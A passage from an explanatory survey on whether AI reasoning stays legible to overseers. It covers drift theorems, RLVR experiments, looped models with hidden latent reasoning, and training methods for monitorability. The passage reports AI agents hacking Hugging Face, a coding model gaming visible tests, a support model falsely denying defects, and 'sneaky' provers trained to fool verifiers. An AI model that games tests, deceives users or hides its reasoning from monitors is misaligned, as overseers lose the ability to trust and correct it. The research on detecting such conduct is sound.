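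Claudish is probably a smaller obstacle to oversight than odd language in a chain of thought. Users see it, complain about it and can ask for a plainer version, although the slhck.info author found that instructions to write plain English did not always work. Clark and colleagues cite a 2022 paper which concluded that legal language is hard to understand mainly because of poor writing rather than specialised concepts. The same may be true of Claudish. People are also picking it up, as some picked up words ChatGPT used often, and Deng now describes things as "byte-identical" without meaning to.

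### Messages between agents

There is little public evidence about how agents that work in teams write to one another. Two agents built on the same model might exclude people without inventing a language. They would already share the model's technical vocabulary and habits of abbreviation, so one could write "owner-gated" to the other without explaining it. Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiments showed that groups of identical models can form new conventions, but they did not show that working agents develop private words.

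The best sign that agents' written records are still intelligible is that investigators have been able to use them. METR read about 1,300 raw chains of thought when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Eadicicco describes them as key to the investigation. Chris Painter, who helps to lead METR, worries that a future investigator might find only "numbers everywhere". Eadicicco also reports OpenAI's finding that the chains of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model reveal less about undesirable behaviour than those of older models.

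The volume of text is already a problem. Several agents working on one complex task can produce thousands of words about their steps. Riedl compares this to a thousand people talking out loud. If the hospital used such a team to plan its updates, the engineers might understand any single message but not have time to find the one that mattered.

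## Experiments on what makes a model's language drift during training

Outsiders seldom know how developers trained a released model, so samples of its reasoning can't show them why its language became odd. Researchers can get closer to the causes by training small models and changing only the training method. Sullivan and Koller did this in October 2026, and also argued mathematically that training on results permits unlimited drift and that limiting drift limits performance. The theorems hold under their assumptions, but they concern text that people would rarely write, some of which they could still read.

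### A measure of drift and three theorems

Let x be a prompt, z a chain of thought and y an answer. P(z, y | x) is the probability that human language gives to that chain and answer, and π(z, y | x) is the model's probability. Sullivan and Koller define the model's language drift as the expected KL divergence

LD(π) = Eₓ [ Σ P(z, y | x) · ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ].

The sum covers every possible chain and answer, and Eₓ averages over the prompts people write. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). Nobody can compute P, so the theorems treat it as fixed but unknown.

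This measure of drift is a KL divergence with the human probabilities first, whereas the KL penalty that developers use in training puts the current model's probabilities first. Measured drift is therefore large when a model almost never writes things that people often write. Odd text increases measured drift only by taking probability away from ordinary text.

One theorem states that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) permits unlimited drift:

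sup LD(π_RLVR) = ∞,

where sup is the least upper bound over all training runs in which the expected reward never falls. To prove this, take a model that always writes the chain people would be least likely to write and then gives the best answer. Mix it with the starting model in ever larger proportions. The reward never drops below its starting level, because the check looks only at the answer, while the probability of every other text shrinks towards zero. If the starting model wrote exactly as people do, a mixture with 99% of the odd chain would have drifted by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

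For supervised fine-tuning, there is a finite limit γ:

sup LD(π_SFT) ≤ γ < ∞.

Fine-tuning pulls the model towards a fixed set of examples, which are a fixed distance from human language. But γ can be very large. If some text is a million times rarer in the examples than in human language, the formula for γ gives about a million nats or more. Even 4.6 nats is enough to allow a model that writes gibberish 99% of the time. The examples could also come from another model whose language has drifted.

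The remaining theorem concerns the expected reward R(π). For every limit ε on drift, there is a looser limit δ > ε that permits a higher reward:

max { R(π) : LD(π) ≤ δ } > max { R(π) : LD(π) ≤ ε }.

The model with the highest possible reward always gives the best answer. It therefore gives zero probability to every wrong answer, including those that people sometimes give, which makes its drift infinite. Any model with finite drift can increase its reward by moving a little closer to this model.

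### Whether limiting drift must make a model worse

Suppose a prompt asks for the total cost of some notebooks and pens, and people and the model always write the same plain sentence about adding the two amounts. After writing it, people get the total right 60% of the time and otherwise make the same slip. If the model is right with probability a, its drift is

LD = 0.6 ln(0.6/a) + 0.4 ln(0.4/(1 − a)).

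| Model's accuracy | Drift in nats |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 1.18 |
| 99.99% | 3.01 |

A limit of 0.31 nats would cap the model at 90% accuracy, as the theorem requires. Yet the model has "drifted" only by making fewer mistakes than people do, and no word of the chain has changed. The divergence also grows slowly, since each further tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 0.92 nats.

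Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but they still count this as language drift. They give the example of a task so hard that people mostly write a wrong chain followed by a wrong answer. They argue that if a model keeps writing those wrong chains but follows them with right answers, it must be using the words in a different sense.

The reply is persuasive for wrong chains. In the notebook example, though, the chain was fine and people made mistakes only after it, so nothing suggests that its meaning has changed. The reply also doesn't cover the case where the model writes a correct, readable chain that people hardly ever produce. The theorems assume that human language gives every chain a nonzero probability.

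The measure can't distinguish a new idea in plain words from a private code, which is the distinction that matters to people who have to check the system. For example, people had looked for decades for an argument like the one that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture without finding it, so its probability under human language was tiny, but mathematicians understood and simplified it within days. A model that wrote this proof 99% of the time, and otherwise wrote as people do, would have drifted by about 4.6 nats. So would a model that wrote gibberish 99% of the time instead.

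The theorem therefore doesn't show that keeping a model's reasoning intelligible must make the model less capable. Sullivan and Koller say they have not established how steep the trade-off is, and that some tasks may need very little drift. They have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

### Thirty training runs on school arithmetic

RLVR permits drift but doesn't necessarily cause it. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, according to earlier research that Sullivan and Koller cite. Much of its benefit may come from behaviour sharpening, which means drawing out a skill the model already has. They therefore hypothesised that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour and appears mainly when the task is new to the model.

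To test this, they took three base models (models that have only been pretrained), Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained them on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. Each model had five RLVR runs and five supervised fine-tuning runs, with different random seeds, for 30 runs in all. They chose weak models so that school arithmetic could stand in for a difficult new task.

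The experiment measured legibility instead of drift itself:

1. Have the trained model write a chain of thought and an answer.
2. Cut the chain after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%.
3. Show each partial chain, without the question, to three other small models that can follow instructions.
4. Ask each reader to guess the answer that the trained model will give, whether or not it is correct.

In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same training method. A negative gap in the table means the chains were harder to follow after RLVR than after fine-tuning. Each gap is the area between two curves, so its sign is easier to interpret than its size.

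| Model | Correct before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Gap for other models | Gap for sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The base models often answered and then invented further questions, so the first column counts a response as correct if either its first or its last answer is right. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of the improvement in its measured score under RLVR came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their chains became harder to follow. When Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, all the gaps kept the same sign.

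More surprisingly, sibling Llama runs, which started from the same model and trained on the same problems, were worse at following one another's chains after RLVR than after fine-tuning. The same was true of Gemma. This resembles the incompatible codes of separately trained Hanabi agents and suggests that a second model trained in the same way may not reliably follow the first model's chains.

At least some of this has a less worrying explanation. The fine-tuned runs were all trained to imitate the same worked solutions, so their chains had a similar style, while nothing gave the RLVR runs a common style. The outside readers may also have been trained on text like those solutions. If so, the fine-tuned chains would be familiar to them without being any closer to human language in general.

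In one of the paper's examples, Llama adds up the sheep in two towns, calls the result the total for three towns, and then adds the third. A reader who stopped there would guess the wrong answer, but anyone who read to the end could follow it. In another, Llama calls a grooming bill the cost of the dog. Sullivan and Koller take this as a change in what the words refer to, though it could be careless wording. Fine-tuned Gemma made worse errors, at one point subtracting 15 from 15 and getting 5. None of the paper's examples look like "disclaimer illusions".

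In the three reported Llama runs trained with RLVR, replacing a chain with one of similar length from another problem lowered the probability of the original answer by about 0.6, so these models were evidently using the content of their chains.

The experiment is weak evidence about frontier systems because it used one set of easy problems, models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and small models as readers. The claim that new tasks cause drift rests on comparing Qwen with two other models, which differ from it in many ways besides their skill at arithmetic. Training one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks would be a better test.

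### When RLVR makes reasoning more informative

Other experiments have found that reasoning can become more useful to a reader during RLVR, even though nothing rewards this. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied when this happens. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, code, science and instruction-following problems, separately and in combination. Both models had already learned from long chains of thought.

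Their main measure is how well the text reveals what influenced an answer. The researchers put a hint in the prompt, and another model judged from the chain of thought whether the hint had made a difference. The score is the share of real influences the judge detected, multiplied by the share of cases without any influence that it correctly identified. A judge that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case scores 0.64. This score differs from legibility because a perfectly readable chain can score badly if it never mentions the hint.

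| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Everything except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early. The early figures are probably somewhat too high because they are the best scores from the first 300 steps, and with a noisy measure some checkpoint will usually beat the starting score by luck. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Problems graded on whether the response follows explicit instructions helped most, and they also helped when the researchers added them after other training. Science problems alone made Qwen3-4B slightly worse on science and much worse on code.

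Two further comparisons used only the smaller model and mathematics problems. The average score after training was 0.39 when the model trained on problems it could already solve at least half the time, and 0.21 when it trained on problems it usually failed. Raising the response limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also lowered the score, from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy rose slightly. OpenAI's earlier *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. The two findings can both be true, because OpenAI varied how long a trained model reasons, while Xiong and colleagues varied how long the model's responses could be during training.

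Xiong and colleagues attribute much of the gain to sharpening, in which a model settles on a narrower set of reasoning patterns. On medical questions, the smaller model scored better when its responses were less varied (the correlation between score and variety was −0.82). This fits well with Qwen's result on school arithmetic. When RLVR mostly brings out an existing skill, reasoning may stay readable or become more informative. The hard problems give weaker support to the idea that new skills cause drift, because the model learned little from them. Its score there may be low because it didn't sharpen, not because it started writing in a new way.

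A higher score also doesn't guarantee that the model relies more on its chain of thought. As scores rose, the answers depended more on the prompt and, if anything, less on the chain of thought. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could give "a false sense of monitorability", with the chain of thought serving as a plausible commentary. They therefore also altered the conclusions of chains of thought to see whether the answers changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, this test mostly agreed with the main measure, but for the smaller model the agreement varied by subject.

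These results would favour training the hospital's planning system on varied problems that it can already sometimes solve. However, developers use RLVR largely for problems that models can't yet solve, so the conditions they most want to train in are less favourable.

### Latent reasoning and looped models

Both groups studied text that a model writes. A model needs to write less as it relies more on latent reasoning, so its text may omit most of its reasoning even when the English is perfect.

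An ordinary transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer uses the results of the layers below it at the current token and earlier ones. A model with 60 layers can therefore perform at most 60 operations in sequence before it writes a token, however long the text is. The new token then goes into the first layer as input and can start another 60. So, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues, any sufficiently long sequence of reasoning in such a model has to pass through the written text.

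One token of text from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the internal activity behind it consists of thousands of numbers. This narrow channel is inefficient for the model but convenient for people, because whatever passes through it has to take the form of words, even if the model's use of those words later drifts.

A looped model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Twenty layers run four times give a depth of 80 with the parameters of 20. The steps are:

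1. Turn the text so far into lists of numbers.
2. Pass them through the shared layers.
3. Feed the result back into the same layers, as many times as the design allows.
4. Produce the next token from the final result.

Nothing in the intermediate passes has to correspond to a word. Companies also have good reasons to build such models. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) reports that a looped design beat a standard one, OLMo3, at three sizes after training on 400 billion tokens. At the 700-million-parameter size, the standard design needed 1.7 times as much text to predict equally well. A version of the looped design ran about as fast as the standard one among much smaller models.

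*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes a looped model with only 7 million parameters that solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 internal passes. In earlier looped models, later passes overwrote correct deductions and sometimes undid a finished solution, a problem called "latent overthinking". In both cases, a person reading the written output would not have seen what happened during these passes.

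Sudoku has fixed rules and a familiar goal, so this is evidence of long unwritten reasoning, not alien concepts. But a model that thinks in text draws on patterns of reasoning that people have written down. Ward, Gould and Woodruff suggest in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that without this constraint, models might drift further from human ways of thinking. No experiment has yet tested whether looped models form stranger concepts than ordinary models of the same ability.

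Another design, *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026), removes the limit on depth by carrying the internal state from each token to the next. If the recurrent part has 20 layers, then after 1,000 tokens a computation can have passed through 20,000 layers without being written out, although the work per token stays the same. Zhang notes that the design has yet to show gains in reasoning. If it did, a model could write a page of ordinary-looking text while doing a long calculation that never passed through the words.

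### How much models can do without writing

Latent reasoning became a public issue in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a looped design. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if true. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of an article by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Even twice GPT-4's depth is far short of 20,000 steps of Sudoku, and an ordinary transformer could reach it with more layers.

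Astra became harder to monitor than its predecessor and much better at doing tasks without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI attributed this to greater capability and said that neither the architecture nor direct training pressure on the chain of thought was responsible. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that OpenAI did not consider changes in the pretraining data, which may now contain many discussions of how companies monitor reasoning.

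In November, OpenAI published a more systematic study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026). It examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought looks like, which is called controllability.

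Models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more reasoning without writing it down. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next tokens is one in ten. Some changes to the architecture also increased unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call their measures of unwritten reasoning and controllability imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to understand through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

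draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity and argues that looping can add to the effect. The link is awkward for hopes about shared language. Predicting human text is the training that gives a model its human vocabulary in the first place, and getting better at it also seems to reduce how much the model needs to write. A model could know human language better than any of its predecessors while putting less of its reasoning into words.

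In this kind of loss, the chain skips steps that the model can take internally, but the words keep their meanings, so there is no drift. This would be a problem for the weaker readers in Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, who depended on having the steps written out, but it need not always be. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) asks whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning, and the introduction to the Chinese translation summarises the answer as no. Raschka thinks a stronger model writes less mainly because it makes fewer mistakes and so backtracks less. If so, the shorter text mostly leaves out dead ends. Researchers could test this by giving weaker readers the short chains and the long ones, with the dead ends removed from both, and seeing which help more.

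Being able to solve a problem without writing also doesn't mean that a model will do so when it can write. The problems it can solve this way are also still fairly small. Ward and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks a model completes half the time without written reasoning, measured by how long a person would typically need, has doubled roughly every year. With written reasoning, it has doubled every few months. At a doubling every six months, tasks done with writing become four times as long in a year, while those done without it become twice as long. On these trends, models would still need written reasoning for the longest tasks. The part of a hospital update plan that its engineers never see written down would grow, but it would become a smaller share of the whole plan.

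## Training methods meant to keep models intelligible, and what they cost

Developers can reward a model for intelligible text, train it on human judgements, or choose a design that people can inspect. Sullivan and Koller's third theorem implies that any limit on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, but it doesn't establish by how much. Researchers have measured how much several methods reduce performance, and the effect ranges from almost nothing to a large loss of accuracy.

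### A reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language, as *DeepSeek-R1* defines it, is

(words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought).

If an English chain of thought has 1,000 words and 50 of them are Chinese, the share of words in English is 0.95. The developers added this share to the reward for a correct answer.

A smaller model was trained with and without a reward for keeping to one language. Without the reward, its language consistency fell as training went on. With the reward, its consistency stayed stable, its mathematics scores were comparable and its coding scores were slightly lower.

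This reward counts words rather than switches between languages. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave several models mathematics problems in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 switched languages in 27.1% of its answers, compared with 10.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had trained without the reward. But DeepSeek-R1's switches were short, and 0.38% of its text was in the other language, compared with 0.82% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward also can't detect drift in meaning, so a chain of thought full of phrases like "disclaimer illusions" would get a perfect score for English.

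Mixing languages can also be useful. When Li and colleagues prevented another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, from using English on Chinese mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. One reason may be that some ideas are shorter or clearer in one language. The English word "undefined" takes the model one token, while the Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. On questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, however, the same restriction improved accuracy. The experiment may also overstate how much accuracy a model would lose if it were trained to use one language, because this model had already learned to rely on mixing them.

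Training a model to keep to one language may reduce its accuracy more in languages it knows less well. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that one DeepSeek model kept to the language of the question in English and Chinese but not in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing the reward for language consistency made a small multilingual model more accurate, but it then answered every question in English. However, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which a similar reward restored consistency without reducing accuracy.

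### Prover-verifier games

A solution in plain English can still be hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Human contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made more mistakes and took longer with the trained model's solutions than with those it had written before training.

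The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier rates how likely a solution is to be correct. Each round had these steps:

1. Train the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In its "sneaky" role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
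3. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting versions, and begin the next round.

Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every incorrect one that a sneaky prover could write. In practice, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

The contractors also benefited, although they had no part in the training. In later rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, until they did about as well as with the original model. They got worse at judging sneaky solutions, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this trial had design flaws.

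*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call such a loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The method also depended on the gap in training compute between the two models. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's compute, but training became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

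The contractors knew every concept the solutions used, and without the time limit they could presumably have solved these problems themselves. The trials therefore show that training can make familiar mathematics easier to check, but not that it would help the hospital's engineers with an unfamiliar regularity in how faults spread.

### Separating the answer from its explanation

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by using one model to solve problems and another to explain the solutions. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites each solution for a small verifier and must keep the solver's answer. As in the original game, the translator is also trained in a sneaky role, in which it argues for wrong answers.

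On a school mathematics test, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%. A prover trained much as in the original game scored 22.3%. That drop is far larger than the one Kirchner and colleagues found, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the models. Kim and Lee suggest that this prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. They describe the translations as shorter and more structured, but they had no people judge them.

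This kind of translation can help people check an answer, but it may not show how the solver reached it, and nothing stops the solver's own language from drifting. Engineers might confirm that an update plan is safe without knowing why the system chose it over ten other safe plans.

Another approach is to reward the reasoning itself. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's reasoning affects its answer and whether it is explicit enough to lead another reader to the same answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) alone guaranteed neither. Adding a reward for both properties improved them and preserved accuracy, so training for legibility does not have to make a model less accurate.

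### Rewarding reasoning that is informative about the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought helps to predict its output. If X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output, they want to increase the conditional mutual information

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z).

This is how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already seen the prompt. To estimate it, they have the model answer a prompt x several times, producing n chains z₁, …, zₙ with outputs o₁, …, oₙ. The reward for the i-th attempt is

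rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where π gives the model's own probabilities and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens.

Suppose the output is the single token "reject". The model gives it a probability of 0.8 after the chain that led to it, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other chains. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If "reject" had a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, the reward would be zero. The method therefore gives a model little incentive to explain a decision it makes every time.

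A private code could also earn this reward. If the model always wrote "zebra" before accepting a plan and "teacup" before rejecting one, its reasoning would predict the output perfectly. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the model's response to a given chain of thought can move from the original model's response to the same chain. The original model would not have rejected a plan after reading "teacup", so a model that adopted the code would exceed the limit. They also cap the reward for the most informative chains, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.

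They tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative during earlier training.

| Model | Effect of earlier training | Result of the new training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Shorter reasoning, which AI judges rated 0.31 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4 | Recovered 56% of the lost points and kept 80% of the saving in length |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on coding problems | Reasoning that didn't mention when a program worked only on the visible tests | An AI reader detected 37.4% of such programs, up from 1.4% |
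| GPT-OSS-120B, in customer support | Unclear reasoning behind false denials of product defects | An AI reader detected 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5% |

The figures for the first model come from graduate-level science questions. It recovered only 24% of its lost points on competition mathematics.

In the other two experiments, the models' behaviour changed as well as their reasoning. The share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, and false denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which a model explains what it was already doing, from replacement, in which it reasons and acts differently. The coding model's extra correct programs came mostly from replacement. This improvement is welcome, but the method did more than make existing reasoning clearer.

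The method did little harm to accuracy. The shortened model's score on science questions rose from 44.3% to 46.6%, and applying the method to the original GPT-OSS-120B changed its score by less than one point. Without the limit on changed responses, the shortened model's score fell to 27.4%.

The main drawback was longer reasoning, which grew from an average of 53 to 237 tokens in the coding experiment. Length alone doesn't explain the improved detection of faulty programs, since the reader detected just 3.9% of them when a model rewarded only for writing more reached a similar length. For the shortened model, however, a reward for length did about as well as the new method.

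### Whether informative text is also readable

The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so text can score well by being informative to the model even if people can't read it. An earlier paper by Anwar and colleagues, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), showed that mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for reasoning to be useful to a monitor, which must also be able to extract the information. *Monitorability Is Trainable* likewise separates missing information from poor legibility. Its training addresses the first problem, and it describes legibility as needing further work.

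The limit on changed responses gives some protection, but it ties the meaning of the text to the original model rather than to human usage. If a model already used "marinade" to mean a requirement, the limit would help preserve that private meaning.

The published examples become easier for people to follow after the new training. On one multiple-choice question about neural networks, the shortened model picked the right option after writing that "many are false". After the new training, it gave the same answer but went through the options one by one, usually giving a reason. Three AI judges from different companies also scored the reasoning higher, by about 0.18 or 0.19 points out of 4.

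These judges are AI models, though, and Roytburg and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on how to define legibility. Some define it by what a weak model can check, and others by whether a person can follow the text, though they may use an AI judge to estimate this. A trial like Kirchner and colleagues' would be more convincing. People could read chains from before and after the training, with the answer removed, and predict the output.

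### Training on human similarity judgements

Some methods act on a model's concepts instead of its text. Human-regularised play keeps a system's actions close to human habits, and *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for how vision models group objects.

There are too few human judgements to train a large model directly, so the researchers first made a "teacher". They adjusted an existing vision model's representations to reproduce people's odd-one-out choices, including how uncertain people were. The teacher matched 61.7% of the choices, close to the possible maximum of about 67%. It then labelled a large collection of sets of three photographs, and the researchers fine-tuned other vision models to match its labels.

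The biggest change was in how the models related broad categories. One model had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the training, it placed lizards closer to other animals. On triplets from very different categories, the models' agreement with people rose from 36–57% to 66–69%.

The models also got better at most other tasks. When they had to learn new categories from one labelled picture each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. On photographs that models often misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

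This is the clearest case in which making a model more human-like also made it more capable. But the tests mostly involved recognising things that people have already sorted into categories, so human groupings were likely to help. They might help less in chess or protein folding, where a machine may do well because it groups things differently. If the hospital trained its system on the engineers' judgements of which faults are similar, the system's concept of a fault might become easier for them to understand, but the training could also weaken a useful distinction that they had never noticed.

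### Models with few connections

Most language models are dense, meaning they use nearly all their weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections inside the network. This makes any one calculation hard to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

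For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to produce the matching closing mark. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

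A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text. The researchers predicted that the signal would weaken as a list gets longer, and the model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is much better evidence that researchers understand a model than finding a plausible label for a neuron.

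The researchers chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

This method has much greater drawbacks than the others. Making a model of a given size sparser reduces its ability, and although a larger model can make up for this, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. The drawbacks might be smaller if a sparse model were trained alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that convert the activity of each into that of the other. People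 could then study the sparse model in place of the dense one, but the results so far are preliminary.

A model with few connections also won't necessarily use familiar concepts. Quotation marks and brackets are human inventions, so it isn't surprising that people recognised them. A sparse model that outperformed people might contain a small, simple circuit built around something people have no concept for.

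### The choice between written and latent reasoning

Developers can also preserve intelligibility by avoiding designs that move reasoning out of the text. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and many co-authors from AI companies and research institutes make the best-known case for this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argue that ordinary transformers must write out their reasoning on hard enough tasks and tend to do so even on easier ones, and that people can usually understand the text.

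Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how informative a model's written reasoning is, publish the results, and take them into account when choosing an architecture or deciding which version of a model to release. They don't ask developers to preserve written reasoning in all circumstances, and they accept that an unconditional promise to keep it in its current form might rule out better safety methods.

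The main argument for latent reasoning is that it improves performance. Looped models have shown gains, so a company that refuses to use such designs might fall behind one that does.

A further argument for latent reasoning is that developers would give up less than it seems. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, though it still considers this critical. The reasons include the growth of unwritten reasoning and controllability, and the increasing overlap between models' reasoning and their messages to people and other systems, which developers have to supervise. Pachocki hopes to supplement the text with monitors that have direct access to a model's internal activity. If such tools worked well enough, developers would lose much less by adopting latent reasoning.

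Methods for reading a model's internal activity don't yet work that well, as the errors of natural language autoencoders show, whereas written reasoning has already helped METR's investigators. The published gains from looped designs come mostly from small models, so it is unclear how much a frontier developer would lose if its models still reasoned in text. On current evidence, the case for keeping reasoning in text seems stronger, at least until researchers can read internal activity more reliably.

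Some designs fall between the two. Korbak and colleagues suggest hybrids that use some latent reasoning but keep part of the process visible. In the post *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and Mariia propose training a model to stop early in its stack of layers when the next token is easy to predict, which would leave less room for unwritten computation. They expect this to make reasoning easier to monitor but have not shown that it does.

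### Whether readable text still reflects the reasoning

A reward for readable reasoning might make the text look better without keeping it true to how the model reaches its answers. For this reason, OpenAI has tried not to reward or penalise its models' reasoning. Pachocki argues that if training scores only the result, it creates no direct incentive to hide anything in the chain of thought. DeepSeek's language reward and the mutual-information objective both score the reasoning itself.

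One reply is that some rewards encourage misreporting more than others. A reward based on a count of English words doesn't favour one conclusion over another, so a model can't increase it by misreporting its reasons. A reward for reasoning that a reader approves of is riskier, because the model can earn it by writing what the reader wants to see. Kirchner and colleagues use a verifier to reward convincing solutions, but only in combination with an independent check of the answer.

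*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that even training only on a model's outputs can make its reasoning less informative, since what the model learns about writing outputs may carry over to the reasoning that comes before it. Two changes to the training improved the trade-off between informative reasoning and performance.

The mutual-information objective at least ties the text to what the model does. Anwar and colleagues tested this by cutting chains of thought short and measuring how much the outcome changed, and by having an AI judge compare the reasoning with the output. Both measures improved in the coding and customer-support experiments. On a set of safety tests, the reasoning became more consistent with the answer but did not influence it more, so a chain of thought can become more useful for predicting a model's behavior without better explaining its causes.

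How serious the objection is depends on what people need the text for. A sound argument is enough for engineers to verify that a plan is safe, even if the system found the plan in some other way. But to know how the system will treat the next plan, they need its actual reasons.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it preserves | For which reader | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-consistency reward | One human language in the reasoning | People who know that language | Slightly lower coding scores, with mathematics scores comparable |
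| Prover-verifier game | Solutions that a reader can check | A small model, and people with 45 seconds per solution | About 60% accuracy instead of 80% |
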